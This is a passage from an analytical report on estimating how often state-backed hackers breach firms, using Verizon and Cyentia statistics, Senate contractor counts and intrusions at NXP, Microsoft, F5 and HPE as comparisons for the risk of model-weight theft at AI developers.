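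The contributors change too, and Verizon attributes part of the 2025 rise in espionage across all industries to changes in which organizations supplied cases. Its press release (Verizon, 2025) still described the move from 3% to 20% as a nearly sixfold surge in espionage-motivated breaches at manufacturers. Some of the increase may well be real. In one category, simple break-ins to web applications with stolen or guessed passwords, espionage rose from 10–20% of breaches to about 62%. Verizon suggests two causes, better data from its partners and a change in the attackers' methods, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

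Sampling error is minor by comparison. The usual margin of error for 212 cases out of 1,060 is about 2.4 percentage points either way, while the share moved by 17 points in a year.

Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the espionage share of manufacturers' breaches fell from 20% to 15%, but the estimated number of espionage breaches rose. It went from 212 to about 268 if 66% of manufacturers' breaches had a known motive in both editions, or to about 327 if that proportion rose to 80%, as it did across the whole dataset. A planner who followed the share would have concluded that the danger was easing. The count isn't much better as a guide, because Verizon's whole dataset nearly doubled between those editions.

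The share of manufacturing cases that involve espionage can describe a single year, but it varies too much to serve as a constant in a risk model. Any model that uses it should allow for at least the 3% to 20% range of the last three editions. The figure also covers manufacturers in general, and chip makers are a tiny and probably much more heavily targeted part of that group.

### Break-ins at chip companies

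Individual cases are better evidence of what states do to chip companies. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that hackers had access to the network of NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars and payment cards, from late 2017 until early 2020. NRC identified them as Chimera, a group that researchers link to China. The hackers logged in with passwords leaked from other services, got around the second login step by changing the phone numbers on accounts, and returned every few weeks to look for new material, including chip designs. NXP learned of the intrusion only because the airline Transavia investigated its own break-in and found connections to NXP's network.

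In 2020 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft described Operation Skeleton Key, its name for a campaign in which one group broke into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies during 2018 and 2019. The name refers to one of the group's methods, altering the servers that check employees' passwords so that a single extra password worked for every account. The intruders wanted chip designs, source code and the development kits that chip companies give to their customers.

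Proofpoint, an American company that filters email, reported in July 2025 that three groups aligned with the Chinese state had sent deceptive emails to Taiwan's chip industry between March and June. The targets included companies that design, make and test chips, their suppliers, and investment analysts who follow the industry. One group posed as a graduate looking for a job. Reuters reported that 15 to 20 organizations were targeted and could not establish whether any attempt had succeeded.

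These cases support the claim that states want chip designs, but they don't give a breach rate because nobody has published the number of firms at risk. CyCraft found the group in seven companies over two years. If it had examined 20 chip companies, the rate would be 7 in 40 firm-years, or 18%. If the denominator were instead 300 Taiwanese chip companies, most of which CyCraft had never examined, the rate would be 7 in 600 firm-years, or about 1%. Both denominators are guesses, and the second would be right only if the group had breached none of the unexamined companies.

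Proofpoint's data on the campaign can't supply the numerator for a breach rate either, because they cover only attempts. An analyst would need to know how often such emails lead to a break-in and then to stolen files, which depends on each target's defenses.

The cases aren't independent, because one team, Chimera, breached both NXP and all seven of CyCraft's companies. Such breaches can also take years to become public. An analyst who counted known intrusions in 2022 would have missed NXP, although the hackers had been gone for two years.

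NXP said that the theft caused no material damage because the designs were too complex to copy from the files alone. Someone who steals a chip design still needs a factory able to produce it, and the factories that make the most advanced chips are few and hard to build. A state could much more easily get the large number of suitable chips needed to run stolen model weights. If states consider how much use they can make of what they steal, the chip industry's experience may understate their interest in weights.

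### The Senate's count of transport contractors

The best official figures for defense contractors come from the Senate inquiry. The U.S. Transportation Command depends on private companies to move American troops and equipment around the world. Airlines in its reserve program provided more than 90% of its passenger capacity. In April 2013 the committee began investigating how much the command knew about break-ins at these companies. It collected counts in three ways, and they give very different rates.

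For the first count, the committee gave the FBI the names of 79 contractors and subcontractors, all subject to a clause requiring them to report certain intrusions, and asked how many it had notified of an intrusion between June 1, 2012 and May 30, 2013. The FBI had notified 16 companies about 20 events. The companies were six airlines, two shipping companies and eight providers of technical and other services. The FBI linked 15 of the events to an "advanced persistent threat", the usual term for a skilled and patient intruder who probably works for a government, and attributed all 15 to China. Nine of the 15 were confirmed successful intrusions, and the other six were serious enough for the FBI to warn the company.

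The second came from the Defense Cyber Crime Center, which runs a voluntary program for contractors to report intrusions. Nine of the 79 companies belonged to it during the year, and seven of those reported a total of 146 incidents, including failed attempts and anomalies. Ten of the incidents, at six companies, were successful intrusions into networks that held Defense Department information. The Center judged that an advanced persistent threat was probably responsible for eight of the ten and possibly responsible for the other two.

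The committee also wrote to 11 contractors to ask about intrusions in the first half of 2013. Eight knew of none. The other three reported 32, including one from August 2013, which was outside that period. Government investigators linked 11 of the 32 intrusions to an advanced persistent threat, and again attributed all 11 to China.

| Who counted | Contractors covered | Successful state-linked intrusions | Intrusions per firm-year | Contractors with at least one |
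|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 79 | 9 in a year | 0.11 | 5 to 9 of 79 (6% to 11%) |
| Defense Cyber Crime Center | 9 | 10 in a year, 2 of them only suspected | 1.1 | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| The contractors themselves | 11 | 11 in about half a year | about 2 | at most 3 of 11 (27%) |

The committee didn't calculate any rates. The rate of 0.11 intrusions per firm-year is nine successful intrusions divided by 79 firm-years, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.22. The FBI contacted four of the 16 companies about two events each, so the nine intrusions affected at least five companies and at most nine.

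The two larger rates come from only a handful of companies. One IT contractor accounted for 24 of the 32 intrusions in the committee's own survey, so a different choice of 11 contractors could have given a very different total. For a proportion of 6 in 9 companies, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 93%.

Even so, the gap between the FBI's figure and the Center's is far too wide to be due to chance alone. All six of the Center's victims were on the FBI's list of 16, so at most ten of the 70 contractors outside the volunteer program were on it. At least two thirds of the program's members therefore had some event the FBI knew about, compared with at most one in seven of the other contractors.

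The volunteers may have been the companies that China most wanted to enter. Companies that join such a program may also look harder for intruders and tell the authorities what they find. The committee's figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. But the FBI's count missed at least one successful intrusion, because the Center counted ten at just six companies and the FBI counted nine in the whole group.

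The Transportation Command knew of the fewest intrusions. It had included the reporting clause in its IT contracts since 2010 and in its transport contracts since October 2012, and the clause applied to more than 80 companies. By August 2013, the command had received two reports. That is a rate of 1% to 3% per firm-year, depending on how many of the companies the clause covered before October 2012, and it includes intrusions of any origin. An estimate based only on the command's records would have been a small fraction of the FBI's.

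The committee's main finding was that the command knew of two of at least 20 successful state-linked intrusions, a total that combines the FBI's nine with the contractors' 11. The Senate Armed Services Committee's press summary, *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, describes them as 20 intrusions in a single year. That is slightly inaccurate, because the two groups cover different periods and one of the 11 happened in August 2013. Neither the Center nor the Defense Security Service, which oversees cleared contractors, could match its own cases to the FBI's, so nobody could establish a complete total.

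The command was uninformed partly because of how contractors read the clause. It wanted them to report any intrusion that gave access to a system holding military information, but none of those who discussed the clause with the committee had read it that way. One airline thought it covered only intrusions that affected the information itself, and an IT contractor thought it covered only a network run by a subcontractor. The company with 24 intrusions had the clause in its contract only as an option, which the command had never exercised. Another contractor said it didn't have enough evidence to tell whether four intrusions were the work of an advanced persistent threat, and the Defense Department later told the committee that they were.

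The recording probability in the datasets depends on attribution as well as detection. The contractor that couldn't attribute its four intrusions had already detected them. In Verizon's data, a case like that would probably have an unknown motive and so be left out of the espionage share.

Defense One's *After hacks, Transcom to require contractors to report data breaches* (2014) reported that the command's head, General Paul Selva, promised to add a reporting requirement to contracts. Contracts had already included a similar requirement for four years, so wording it better would have been more useful.

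The FBI's count is the best of the three for estimating a rate, because it covers a list of firms that the committee fixed before it asked the question. The other two counts are evidence that the FBI's is too low. Four features of the inquiry limit how well the 11% applies to an AI developer.

- A successful intrusion is not necessarily a breach. The committee counted entries into networks, with or without confirmed theft. Its examples do include theft, such as the emails, passwords and source code that the Chinese military took from one contractor between 2008 and 2010.

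- The attackers probably wanted something different. The committee worried mostly about intruders who might study an airline's systems and disrupt troop movements in a war. An intruder with that aim needs a way back in, whereas someone who wants model weights has to find a very large set of files and get them out.

- The committee chose these firms for their military role. Roughly half of the companies that the FBI notified were airlines and shipping lines, which have little in common with a software laboratory. The eight technical and support firms are closer, but the published figures don't give successful intrusions for that group alone.

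- The figures date from 2012 and 2013. China agreed with the United States in 2015 not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and both intruders' methods and companies' defenses have changed a great deal since then.

### Official counts since the inquiry

Later official figures are larger but don't measure the same thing. *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how the Defense Department handles such reports. Reported incidents fell from 3,880 in 2015 to 948 in 2021, according to SoS-VO's *GAO Tells DOD to Ensure Cyber Incidents are Properly Reported and Shared*, a summary on a website for security researchers.

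These totals are weak evidence about contractors. They come from the Department's own cybersecurity service providers, the units that watch its networks, and the victim in each case is a part of the Department, so there is no number of firms to divide by. The totals also include attacks that only make a service unavailable, with no separate count of espionage.

The 76% fall is also hard to interpret. GAO credits the Department with reducing the number of incidents, but the same audit found that the Department lacked complete data on the incidents its staff report, so some of the fall could be missing reports. Nextgov's *DOD Must Enhance Cyber Incident Reporting and Sharing, Watchdog Says* (2022) describes the audit's findings on incidents that harmed the Department's ability to do its work or the availability of its networks. Service providers had no evidence that they had notified the right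 leaders of an estimated 47% of the incidents of this kind that they reported from 2015 through 2020.

GAO found a gap involving contractors much like the one the Senate had described eight years earlier. The Department's service providers sometimes detect incidents that affect contractors, but GAO reported that the Department had not yet decided whether to share information about them with everyone who might need to know. If officials inside the Department may not learn of such an incident, an outside analyst who counts public cases is unlikely to find it.

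An official could repeat the Senate's exercise today with much better data. The Department knows its contractors and receives their reports, and the FBI could check a fixed list of firms against its own notifications, as it did in 2013. This would give an espionage rate for a known number of firms, and it could separate software and research contractors from airlines. No public count of this kind has replaced the 2013 figures.

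### Defenses, clearances and classified networks

Contractors' defenses vary more than those of the handful of companies that train frontier models. A large weapons maker has hundreds of security staff, while its suppliers include machine shops with a dozen employees. Federal rules set 110 minimum security requirements for unclassified systems that hold protected defense information, but for years the Defense Department mostly took contractors' word that they complied. In November 2025, it began phasing a certification program into new contracts. A breach rate averaged across all contractors probably reflects weaker defenses than an AI developer's.

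Chip companies also differ in how closely they resemble AI developers. Fabrication plants contain expensive machines that run old software, and engineers are reluctant to interrupt production to update it. In 2018 a virus on a newly installed tool spread through the plants of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, and stopped production lines. AI developers have no such plants and are more like chip designers without factories, which employ highly paid engineers who need wide access to shared files and run large jobs on computer clusters. An analyst who could choose individual chip companies would keep the designers and be cautious about including companies that run plants.

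Most of an AI developer's staff lack security clearances, but this matters to an estimate of break-ins mainly where an insider helps the hackers. Before someone may handle classified work, the government investigates their background, finances and foreign contacts. This makes it harder for a foreign intelligence service to recruit or plant an employee, but it does little to stop a hacker who enters through an unpatched server.

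Classified networks make a bigger difference. Contractors keep their most sensitive work on systems with no connection to the internet, and the intrusions in the Senate's figures were mostly into ordinary business networks. The military uses those networks heavily, and the Transportation Command estimated that more than 90% of its deployment and distribution transactions ran on unclassified systems. But a spy who breaks into a contractor's email usually still has no easy way to reach the plans for a classified weapon. An AI developer can't isolate its weights in the same way, because it sells access to its models over the internet and the machines that answer customers' requests need a copy of the weights. It can put strong barriers between those machines and its office network. However, the contractors' record shows how often spies reach the outer network but not how often they get from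 there to the most valuable files.

### Who has to report a break-in

Contractors have the strongest duty to report of any group considered so far. Congress followed the 2010 clause, an early attempt, with a provision covering cleared contractors in the defense authorization act for 2013. The current standard clause, in most defense contracts since 2015, requires companies to report an incident to the Department within 72 hours of discovering it. Companies that report late can lose business with their biggest customer, so they have some incentive to comply. But companies can't report intrusions they haven't noticed, and eight of the Senate's 11 contractors said they had noticed none.

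The reports don't reach the public. The 2013 provision bars the Department from sharing a report externally unless the contractor agrees, and the volunteer program normally withholds victims' names. Stricter reporting therefore gives officials more information about contractors but adds few cases to the VCDB or any other public dataset.

Chip makers have no duty to report breaches comparable to that of defense contractors. Many are listed companies, which must disclose a breach that would matter to investors, but the company itself makes the initial judgment. NXP was listed in New York when it discovered the theft of its designs, and it decided that the damage wasn't material. The American four-day disclosure rule came into force only in late 2023, too late to apply to NXP's case, but an AI developer could still reason the same way. It could argue that a competitor with a stolen copy of last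 year's model poses little threat to its revenue, though investors would probably disagree if the copy were of its newest model.

The contractors' rules might not cover every serious breach at an AI developer that sells to the military, because they mostly apply to systems that hold protected defense information, along with incidents that affect support the Department has designated as operationally critical. The Senate committee found this weakness among the airlines. Companies that did less than 0.01% of their business with the command's reserve program in 2011 had pledged more than 57% of the program's long-range international passenger capacity, as the command measures it. They held so little military information that an extensive break-in at one of them might never have met the conditions for a report. A developer with one military contract and millions of commercial customers would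 be in much the same position. If spies copied its weights from a training cluster that held no defense information, the standard clause might not require it to tell the Department. OpenAI's agreements with the Department fall outside the usual procurement rules, so the standard clause applies to them only if the two sides write it in.

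## Is a hand-picked list of technology firms better than an industry slice?

An analyst can list a few firms that resemble frontier AI developers in what they hold and who wants it, instead of taking every firm under one industry code. Dividing the number of confirmed state intrusions at those firms by firm-years gives an espionage rate directly, which no industry slice does, and both counts always cover the same firms. The list can also include firms with different industry codes. The Securities and Exchange Commission classifies Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and networking equipment, as a manufacturer and Microsoft as a software publisher, but the same Russian group broke into both.

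Firms on a hand-picked list face attackers more like those AI developers face than firms in the Information slice do, but the list provides far fewer cases. The analyst also has a lot of freedom in choosing the firms, and anyone drawing up a list today already knows which companies spies have broken into.

### The procedure

1. Describe the resemblance. An AI developer has valuable software that a thief can copy and customer data that a foreign government would like to read.

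2. Turn the description into a membership rule that a stranger could apply and get the same list, using only information from before the counting period. The Senate committee did this when it named its 79 contractors before asking the FBI about intrusions.

3. Fix the period, and decide whether the date of entry, discovery or disclosure places an intrusion inside it.

4. Define success. The loosest definition is any foothold in the firm's own systems. A stricter one is theft of source code, and the strictest is theft of the firm's most guarded asset, which for an AI developer would be its model weights. The analyst should name that asset for each firm before looking at any cases.

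5. Decide whose word is enough to call an intrusion the work of a state.

6. Search for intrusions at every firm on the list with equal effort, divide the count by firm-years, and give an interval.

### Ten companies over seven years

A simple rule is to take the ten largest American technology companies by market value on March 31, 2019. PwC's *Global Top 100 companies by market capitalisation* (2019) gives Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Facebook, Intel, Cisco, Oracle, Adobe, IBM and Salesforce. Their values ranged from $905 billion for Microsoft to $122 billion for Salesforce. Following all ten from April 2019 to March 2026 gives 70 firm-years. In this example, intrusions are dated by discovery and count only if the victim or a government attributed them to a state.

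The rule relies on PwC's sector labels, which follow a stock market classification that puts Amazon in consumer services. The list therefore omits the third most valuable company in the world, despite its huge cloud business. It also has no company whose main business is AI. An analyst could replace Salesforce with Amazon because Amazon is more like an AI developer, and the count below wouldn't change, since there is no publicly known state intrusion into Amazon's own network. But an analyst who makes one sensible swap will find it easier to make another that does change the count.

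Three publicly known intrusions clearly meet these conditions, and all three were at Microsoft.

The first came to light in December 2020. Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network management product made by SolarWinds, and used it to enter the networks of some customers who installed them. Microsoft said the intruders had viewed some of its source code, and later said they had downloaded small parts of the code for three products.

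In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen authentication key to pose as legitimate users and read email in accounts that Microsoft hosts for its customers. A threat summary on the Oregon Legislature's website describes the group as affiliated with China and gives the number of victims as 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, investigated the case and blamed "a cascade of security failures" at Microsoft. The case counts here as one intrusion at Microsoft, although a dataset organized by victim could list it as 22 breaches in many sectors.

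The third case shows how an intrusion can meet one definition of success at first and another later. Microsoft detected a break-in to its corporate email on January 12, 2024, and attributed it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-sponsored group. In its first account that month, Microsoft (2024) said the group had taken emails from senior leaders and from cybersecurity and legal staff, and had initially been looking for information about itself. At that point the company had no evidence of access to source code or AI systems. In a March update, Microsoft (2024) said the group was using secrets found in those emails and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. The group had also increased its password sprays, which try a few common passwords on many accounts, to as much as ten times the January level in February. An analyst who coded the case in January and never updated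 it would have recorded only a foothold.

| What counts as success | Intrusions | Rate per firm-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any foothold in the firm's own systems | 3 | 4.3% | 0.9% to 12.5% |
| Intruders reached source code | 2 | 2.9% | 0.3% to 10.3% |
| The firm confirmed that they copied source code | 1 | 1.4% | 0.04% to 8% |
| Intruders took the most guarded asset | 0 or 1 | 0% or 1.4% | 0% to 5.3%, or 0.04% to 8% |

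The last row depends on which asset counts as Microsoft's most guarded. Storm-0558 had one of the keys that protect customers' accounts, but nobody is known to have taken the complete source code of a main product. Someone who knows about the 2023 case is likely to think of the keys, so the analyst should choose the asset before looking at the cases.

The intervals are very wide. The rate for any foothold implies a 20% chance of at least one intrusion in five years, but the interval gives a range of 4% to 49%.

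Borderline cases could also change the count. Cisco found the tampered SolarWinds software on a small number of its machines, but said nothing to suggest that anyone had used it to get in. Counting Cisco would raise the foothold rate to 5.7%. *Significant Cyber Incidents*, a running timeline by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, includes an attack just outside the period, in April 2026, on an Italian IT company owned by IBM's local arm. Authorities suspect Salt Typhoon, but the investigation isn't finished. If the period had ended in September, the analyst would have had to decide whether suspicion is enough and whether to treat a subsidiary as IBM.

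### Three intrusions at one company

The intervals in the table assume that intrusions are independent and that all ten companies face the same rate, which is hard to believe. All three intrusions hit the same company, which would happen only one time in a hundred if each were independently and equally likely to hit any of the ten.

The same group carried out two of the three breaches, since Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's current name for the group behind the SolarWinds campaign. It may have come back because it succeeded the first time. Attackers can also use what they stole in one intrusion to carry out the next, as this group did with stolen emails in early 2024. The table therefore counts the January break-in and the March discovery as one event, although Microsoft announced them separately.

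A cautious analyst can count companies instead of intrusions. One company in ten had at least one intrusion in seven years, or about 1.5% a year, with an interval from almost zero to 8%. This avoids the problem of repeat intrusions, but it ignores that spies kept returning to Microsoft.

The 4.3% average doesn't describe the ten companies well, because all 3 intrusions in the 7 years were at Microsoft. The other nine companies had none in 63 firm-years, so their annual rate could be anything up to about 6%. Microsoft is an unusually attractive target because it runs email and login systems for governments. It also sells security services, which makes it unusually good at finding intruders.

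### Google in 2009

The best-known state-linked intrusion at a large technology company came a decade before this period. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that in mid-December 2009 the company detected an attack on its corporate network that originated in China and led to the theft of intellectual property. Google believed a primary goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers seem to have got into only two accounts, where they saw details such as subject lines but not the emails themselves.

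Applying the 2019 list to earlier years to include this case would be a mistake, because companies made that list by doing well over the preceding decade. A company that spies had crippled in 2011 could not have made the list. According to PwC, Salesforce was worth $4 billion in March 2009 and Adobe $11 billion, far too little to be among the ten largest. Facebook wasn't yet listed on a stock exchange.

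The right method is to draw a new list as of March 2009 and count intrusions from then on. Google would have qualified, since it was worth $110 billion and was one of 27 companies in the world worth at least $100 billion. Following that list for ten years adds 100 firm-years. If Google's were the only qualifying intrusion in that decade, the combined foothold rate for both lists would be 4 in 170 firm-years, or 2.4% a year, with an interval from 0.6% to 6%. The true count may be higher, because Intel, which was also large enough in 2009, told investors about a sophisticated incident in January 2010, around the time of Google's, but didn't say who was behind it.

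Even Google's case doesn't clearly pass the attribution rule. The company traced the attack to China but didn't accuse the Chinese government. In *Google's New Approach*, written the day after Google's announcement, Villeneuve (2010) described the government's role as unclear. Dark Reading's *Chinese Spy Agency Behind Google Cyber Attack, Report Claims* covered a report that blamed a spy agency. On this evidence, Google counts if the analyst accepts outside researchers' judgments, but not if the attribution must come from the victim or a government. Under that stricter rule, the 2009 list may have no qualifying intrusions.

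### F5 and Hewlett Packard Enterprise

For an analyst with only three cases, two recent ones look like ideal additions. F5 is a Seattle company whose BIG-IP products manage and protect traffic to its customers' applications. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice filed for investors, the company learned on August 9, 2025 that a state-backed intruder had gained long-term access to the systems where it develops BIG-IP. The intruder had taken part of the source code and details of flaws that F5 was still working on. This is about as close to the theft of model weights as any public case at a technology company. F5 named no country, but TechInformed relayed a Bloomberg report that American officials suspected a group based in China.

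Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) disclosed that it believed Midnight Blizzard had been taking data from a small percentage of its mailboxes since May 2023, and that this was probably related to an earlier theft of some SharePoint files. Bajak (2024) reported the disclosure for the Associated Press in *HP Enterprise admits suspected state-backed Russian hackers broke into its email system*, and Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024) reproduces the filing.

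F5 and HPE were nowhere near the top ten in 2019, so the only reason to add them is that spies are known to have broken into them. This error, called selection on outcomes, always pushes the rate up, because a firm chosen for its breach is certain to add an intrusion but adds only seven firm-years. Adding these two firms gives 5 intrusions in 84 firm-years and raises the foothold rate from 4.3% to 6%. Adding ten known victims would raise it to 9.3%. As more are added, the rate approaches one in seven, or 14%, which reflects only the length of the period, however safe or dangerous the industry really is.

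The analyst can include F5 honestly by widening the rule until F5 qualifies and counting every other firm that then qualifies. Suppose a lower limit on market value brings in 100 American technology companies. The five known intrusions over their 700 firm-years would give an annual rate of only 0.7%. Adding F5 and HPE alone raises the estimate, but adding their peers as well lowers it. The 0.7% figure would be too low, however, unless the analyst had searched for intrusions at the other 88 companies as carefully as at the first twelve. That search would probably find intrusions at several of them, including SolarWinds.

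Using a list from a past date doesn't entirely solve the problem, because someone in 2026 still picks the rule for choosing companies. Microsoft ranked first in 2019, so including only the five largest companies would have doubled the rate to 8.6%. An analyst can limit the effect of this choice by reporting the result under several reasonable rules, or by publishing a list now and counting intrusions from here on. The second option is cleaner but will take years to produce a usable number.

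### Who finds out, and when

Famous companies probably disclose more of their intrusions than obscure ones, but they may not disclose all of them. Google called its 2010 announcement an unusual step, and said that at least twenty other large companies had been similarly targeted. The report that Dark Reading covered put the number at 33. Only a handful, such as Adobe, said at the time that they had been targeted. If five of the 34 companies, counting Google, did so, the recording probability for that campaign was about 15%, and the true rate would be almost seven times the recorded one. Some of the 33 may have kept the attackers out, and American listed companies had no four-day disclosure rule in 2010, so 15% is too crude to use as a correction. But it suggests that some of the nine companies with no known intrusions have had one.

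Companies also depend on others to discover intrusions. Someone had to notify Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) twice, in June 2023 about the SharePoint files and in December about the mailboxes. After the first notice, HPE took steps meant to remove the intruders and judged the theft immaterial. The second intrusion involved personal information, and HPE reported to Maryland's attorney general in its *Notice of Data Event* that the incident might affect 33 state residents. If the hackers had taken only the SharePoint files, the public might never have heard about the theft.

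Disclosure can be slow even after a company discovers an intrusion. The Justice Department decided on September 12, 2025 that F5 should delay its announcement, and the company filed on October 15, 67 days after it learned of the intrusion. Senator Cassidy's letter to F5 mentions access to its systems as early as 2023. The intrusion would be dated to 2023 by entry or 2025 by discovery, but an analyst counting in September 2025 would have missed it either way. The last year or two of any period will therefore look safer than it was.

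### Published lists of intrusions

Several organizations and researchers publish lists of serious intrusions, but these lists don't estimate a rate. CSIS has kept its timeline since 2006 and concentrates on attacks on governments, defense and high-tech companies, along with economic crimes that cost more than $1 million. The timeline has no fixed list of firms, so it can't be used to calculate the share that were breached. The entries also depend on what the editors noticed. Those for late 2025 and early 2026 include an attack on a Russian bread factory but not the theft of F5's source code, even though Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of 'Catastrophic' Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reported that a senior American official was alarmed by it. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2025) does include F5.

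In *Cybersecurity*, a report for Congress on selected cyberattacks between 2012 and 2024, Jaikaran (2025) notes that states sometimes direct private companies or criminal groups to carry out attacks. A count of confirmed state intrusions will therefore miss any that were mistaken for ordinary crime. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy, has compiled a collection of high-stakes breaches, but like Jaikaran's report, it is a set of examples.

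These lists are useful in the sixth step of the procedure, after the analyst has settled on the firms. Searching every list for each firm's name reduces the chance of missing a case. Choosing the comparison firms from any of these lists would repeat the F5 error on a larger scale.

### Hyperscale companies and young laboratories

The ten largest technology companies have large security teams and can watch their networks closely, but they also have accounts and software that have built up over decades. Midnight Blizzard first got into Microsoft through a disused test account. A laboratory that is a few years old has fewer old accounts and less old software, but also a smaller security team. Its small size may not protect it, because an intelligence service that wants model weights needs to get into only a few systems.

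RAND, an American research organization, argued in a study of how to protect model weights that adequate security would require far more investment than developers seemed likely to make. If that is still true, the ten companies' record probably understates the risk to an independent developer, at least for the loosest definition of success. For that definition, an analyst could reasonably start in the upper half of the 0.9% to 12.5% interval. The list is much less useful for estimating the risk of weight theft, because it contains at most one comparable case.

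## How much does the estimate change with the firms chosen?

Ten hand-picked technology companies had three known state intrusions in seven years, which is too few to tell an annual rate of 1% from one of 12%. Sector statistics rest on thousands of cases. An analyst can multiply the annual chance that a firm in a sector has a security incident, from the IRIS, by the espionage share of that sector's breaches, from the DBIR. For the Information sector, this gives 8.4% × 16%, or about 1.3% a year. With other choices of firms, the same method gives estimates from zero to more than 4%.

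### How Cyentia estimates the chance of an incident

The Cyentia Institute published the current IRIS in 2025, with sponsorship from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Earlier editions modeled how often organizations had incidents over a fixed ten-year period. The 2025 edition models how that frequency changes over time, by counting each organization's incidents in a 12-month window that moves forward through the record from 2008 to 2024.

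They then fit a random-effects model to the counts. The model gives each sector or revenue band its own frequency but assumes that these frequencies are related. The estimate for a group with few incidents therefore also draws on data from the other groups, which moves it closer to the overall average than the group's own data would suggest. The model gives the probability that an organization has no incidents in a year, one incident, two, and so on. The published figure is the probability of at least one.

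Cyentia's estimate for a typical firm was 9.3% in 2024. It also charts eight of its twenty sectors: manufacturing at 11.2%, public administration at 10.9%, healthcare at 9.1%, information at 8.4%, retail at 7.3%, finance at 6.8%, utilities at 4.5% and entertainment at 4.1%. It doesn't chart the professional sector.

These are the chances of any significant incident. A breach by a foreign intelligence service would normally fall under only two of the study's nine incident patterns, system intrusion and insider misuse. The 2024 figures may also rise, because incidents can take a long time to become public. Cyentia's data showed a dip in the last quarter of 2024, but the news-monitoring service Feedly had found more than 3,500 incidents for the same months, enough to make up the shortfall.

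### Information and manufacturing change places

In the study's chart for the latest year, a manufacturer is a third more likely to have an incident than an information company. But an appendix gives each sector's probability relative to the median, with information at 1.55 and manufacturing at 1.03. By those figures, the information company is about 50% more likely to have one.

Cyentia doesn't explain the reversal, but the most likely reason is that the two charts cover different periods. The appendix updates a chart from the 2022 edition, when the model covered ten years at once. A typical manufacturer's annual chance was about 2% fifteen years ago, so any average over a decade would be well below 11.2%. Finance also fits this explanation, since it is near the top of the appendix ranking, at 1.44, but only sixth of the eight sectors in the latest-year chart. Cyentia says that finance's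 incident rate has fallen over time and that the information sector is well below its peak.

A third comparison in the study measures each sector's incidents relative to its number of firms, using counts from the business data company Dun & Bradstreet. Manufacturing, which ranks first by another method, has historically had fewer incidents than its number of firms would predict, while information has had more. An estimate for the coming year should probably use the latest-year figures, though a single bad year affects those most.

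### The multiplication, sector by sector

Cyentia doesn't chart professional services, so an analyst has to estimate that figure from the appendix ratios. The ratio is 1.50 for professional services and 1.55 for information, so scaling down information's 8.4% gives about 8.1%. Scaling from entertainment instead gives 6.5%, and scaling from manufacturing gives 16.3%, because the appendix and the latest-year chart differ so much for manufacturers.

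The espionage shares in the table come from Verizon's 2026 edition, except the 13% for all firms, which Verizon gives for its whole dataset in the full report. (It is slightly lower than the average of about 15% for the nineteen sectors, probably because records with no known industry contain less espionage.)

| Sector | Chance of an incident in a year | Espionage share of breaches | Product, per year | Chance of at least one in five years |
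|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 9.3% | 13% | 1.2% | 6% |
| Information | 8.4% | 16% | 1.3% | 7% |
| Manufacturing | 11.2% | 15% | 1.7% | 8% |
| Professional | about 8.1% | 5% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Retail | 7.3% | 19% | 1.4% | 7% |
| Utilities | 4.5% | 71% | 3.2% | 15% |
| Public administration | 10.9% | 33% | 3.6% | 17% |
| Healthcare | 9.1% | 2% | 0.2% | 1% |

The products differ by a factor of about 20, almost entirely because of the espionage shares, which differ by a factor of 35 in the table. The incident chances differ by a factor of 2.5.

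Some of the results are implausible. A retailer's estimated risk from spies is slightly higher than a software company's. In four sectors, including wholesale trade and the management of companies, Verizon lists financial motives for 100% of breaches and no espionage, so the product is zero. The management sector consists mainly of holding companies, and Alphabet is a holding company. Classifying it there would give Google DeepMind an estimated espionage risk of zero.

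### What the multiplication mixes up

An appendix to the 2026 DBIR warns against using its figures this way. The risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue explains there that although ransomware was present in 48% of breaches, that doesn't mean any organization has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. Verizon's data includes an attack only if it succeeded, someone noticed it, a contributor had the case, and the case met the quality rules. An espionage share therefore describes only breaches that met all these conditions. Multiplying that share by an incident probability to get around this problem creates several others.

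IRIS counts incidents, but the DBIR share applies to breaches. In Verizon's data, 1,099 of the 1,703 incidents in Information were breaches, or 65%. If the same proportion held in IRIS, the chance of a breach would be 5.4%, and multiplying it by the DBIR share would give 0.9%. For manufacturing, the correction lowers the estimate from 1.7% to 1.3%. The correction is rough because the two organizations collect different mixtures of incidents.

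The datasets also differ in which breaches they capture. Cyentia acknowledges that its public sources underrepresent events that have no immediately visible effect or that carry no legal duty to disclose. Spying often fits both descriptions. Verizon also gets cases from investigators who never publish the victims' names. If most espionage breaches reach the DBIR but not the public record, the analyst should add them to IRIS's 8.4% instead of treating them as part of it.

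The years don't match either. IRIS stops at the end of 2024, while the 2026 DBIR covers November 2024 to October 2025, so they overlap by only two months. The 2025 edition fits the period better, and its 20% share for manufacturing raises that product to 2.2%. The 2024 edition's 3% share gives 0.3%.

A smaller mistake is to treat the published probability as an incident rate. It is the chance of at least one incident in a year, but some companies have several, and any of them could be espionage. If incidents arrive independently, the 8.4% corresponds to about 0.088 incidents per firm-year, and the chance of at least one espionage incident is 1.39% instead of 1.34%. The difference is too small to matter for a typical firm, but it grows for very large companies that have several incidents a year.

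### Breaches in Northern America

An analyst may prefer the espionage share for Northern America, where most leading AI developers are based. That share is 3%, far below the shares for other regions.

| Region | Breaches | Espionage share | Information's 8.4% × this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 2,855 | 36% | 3.0% |
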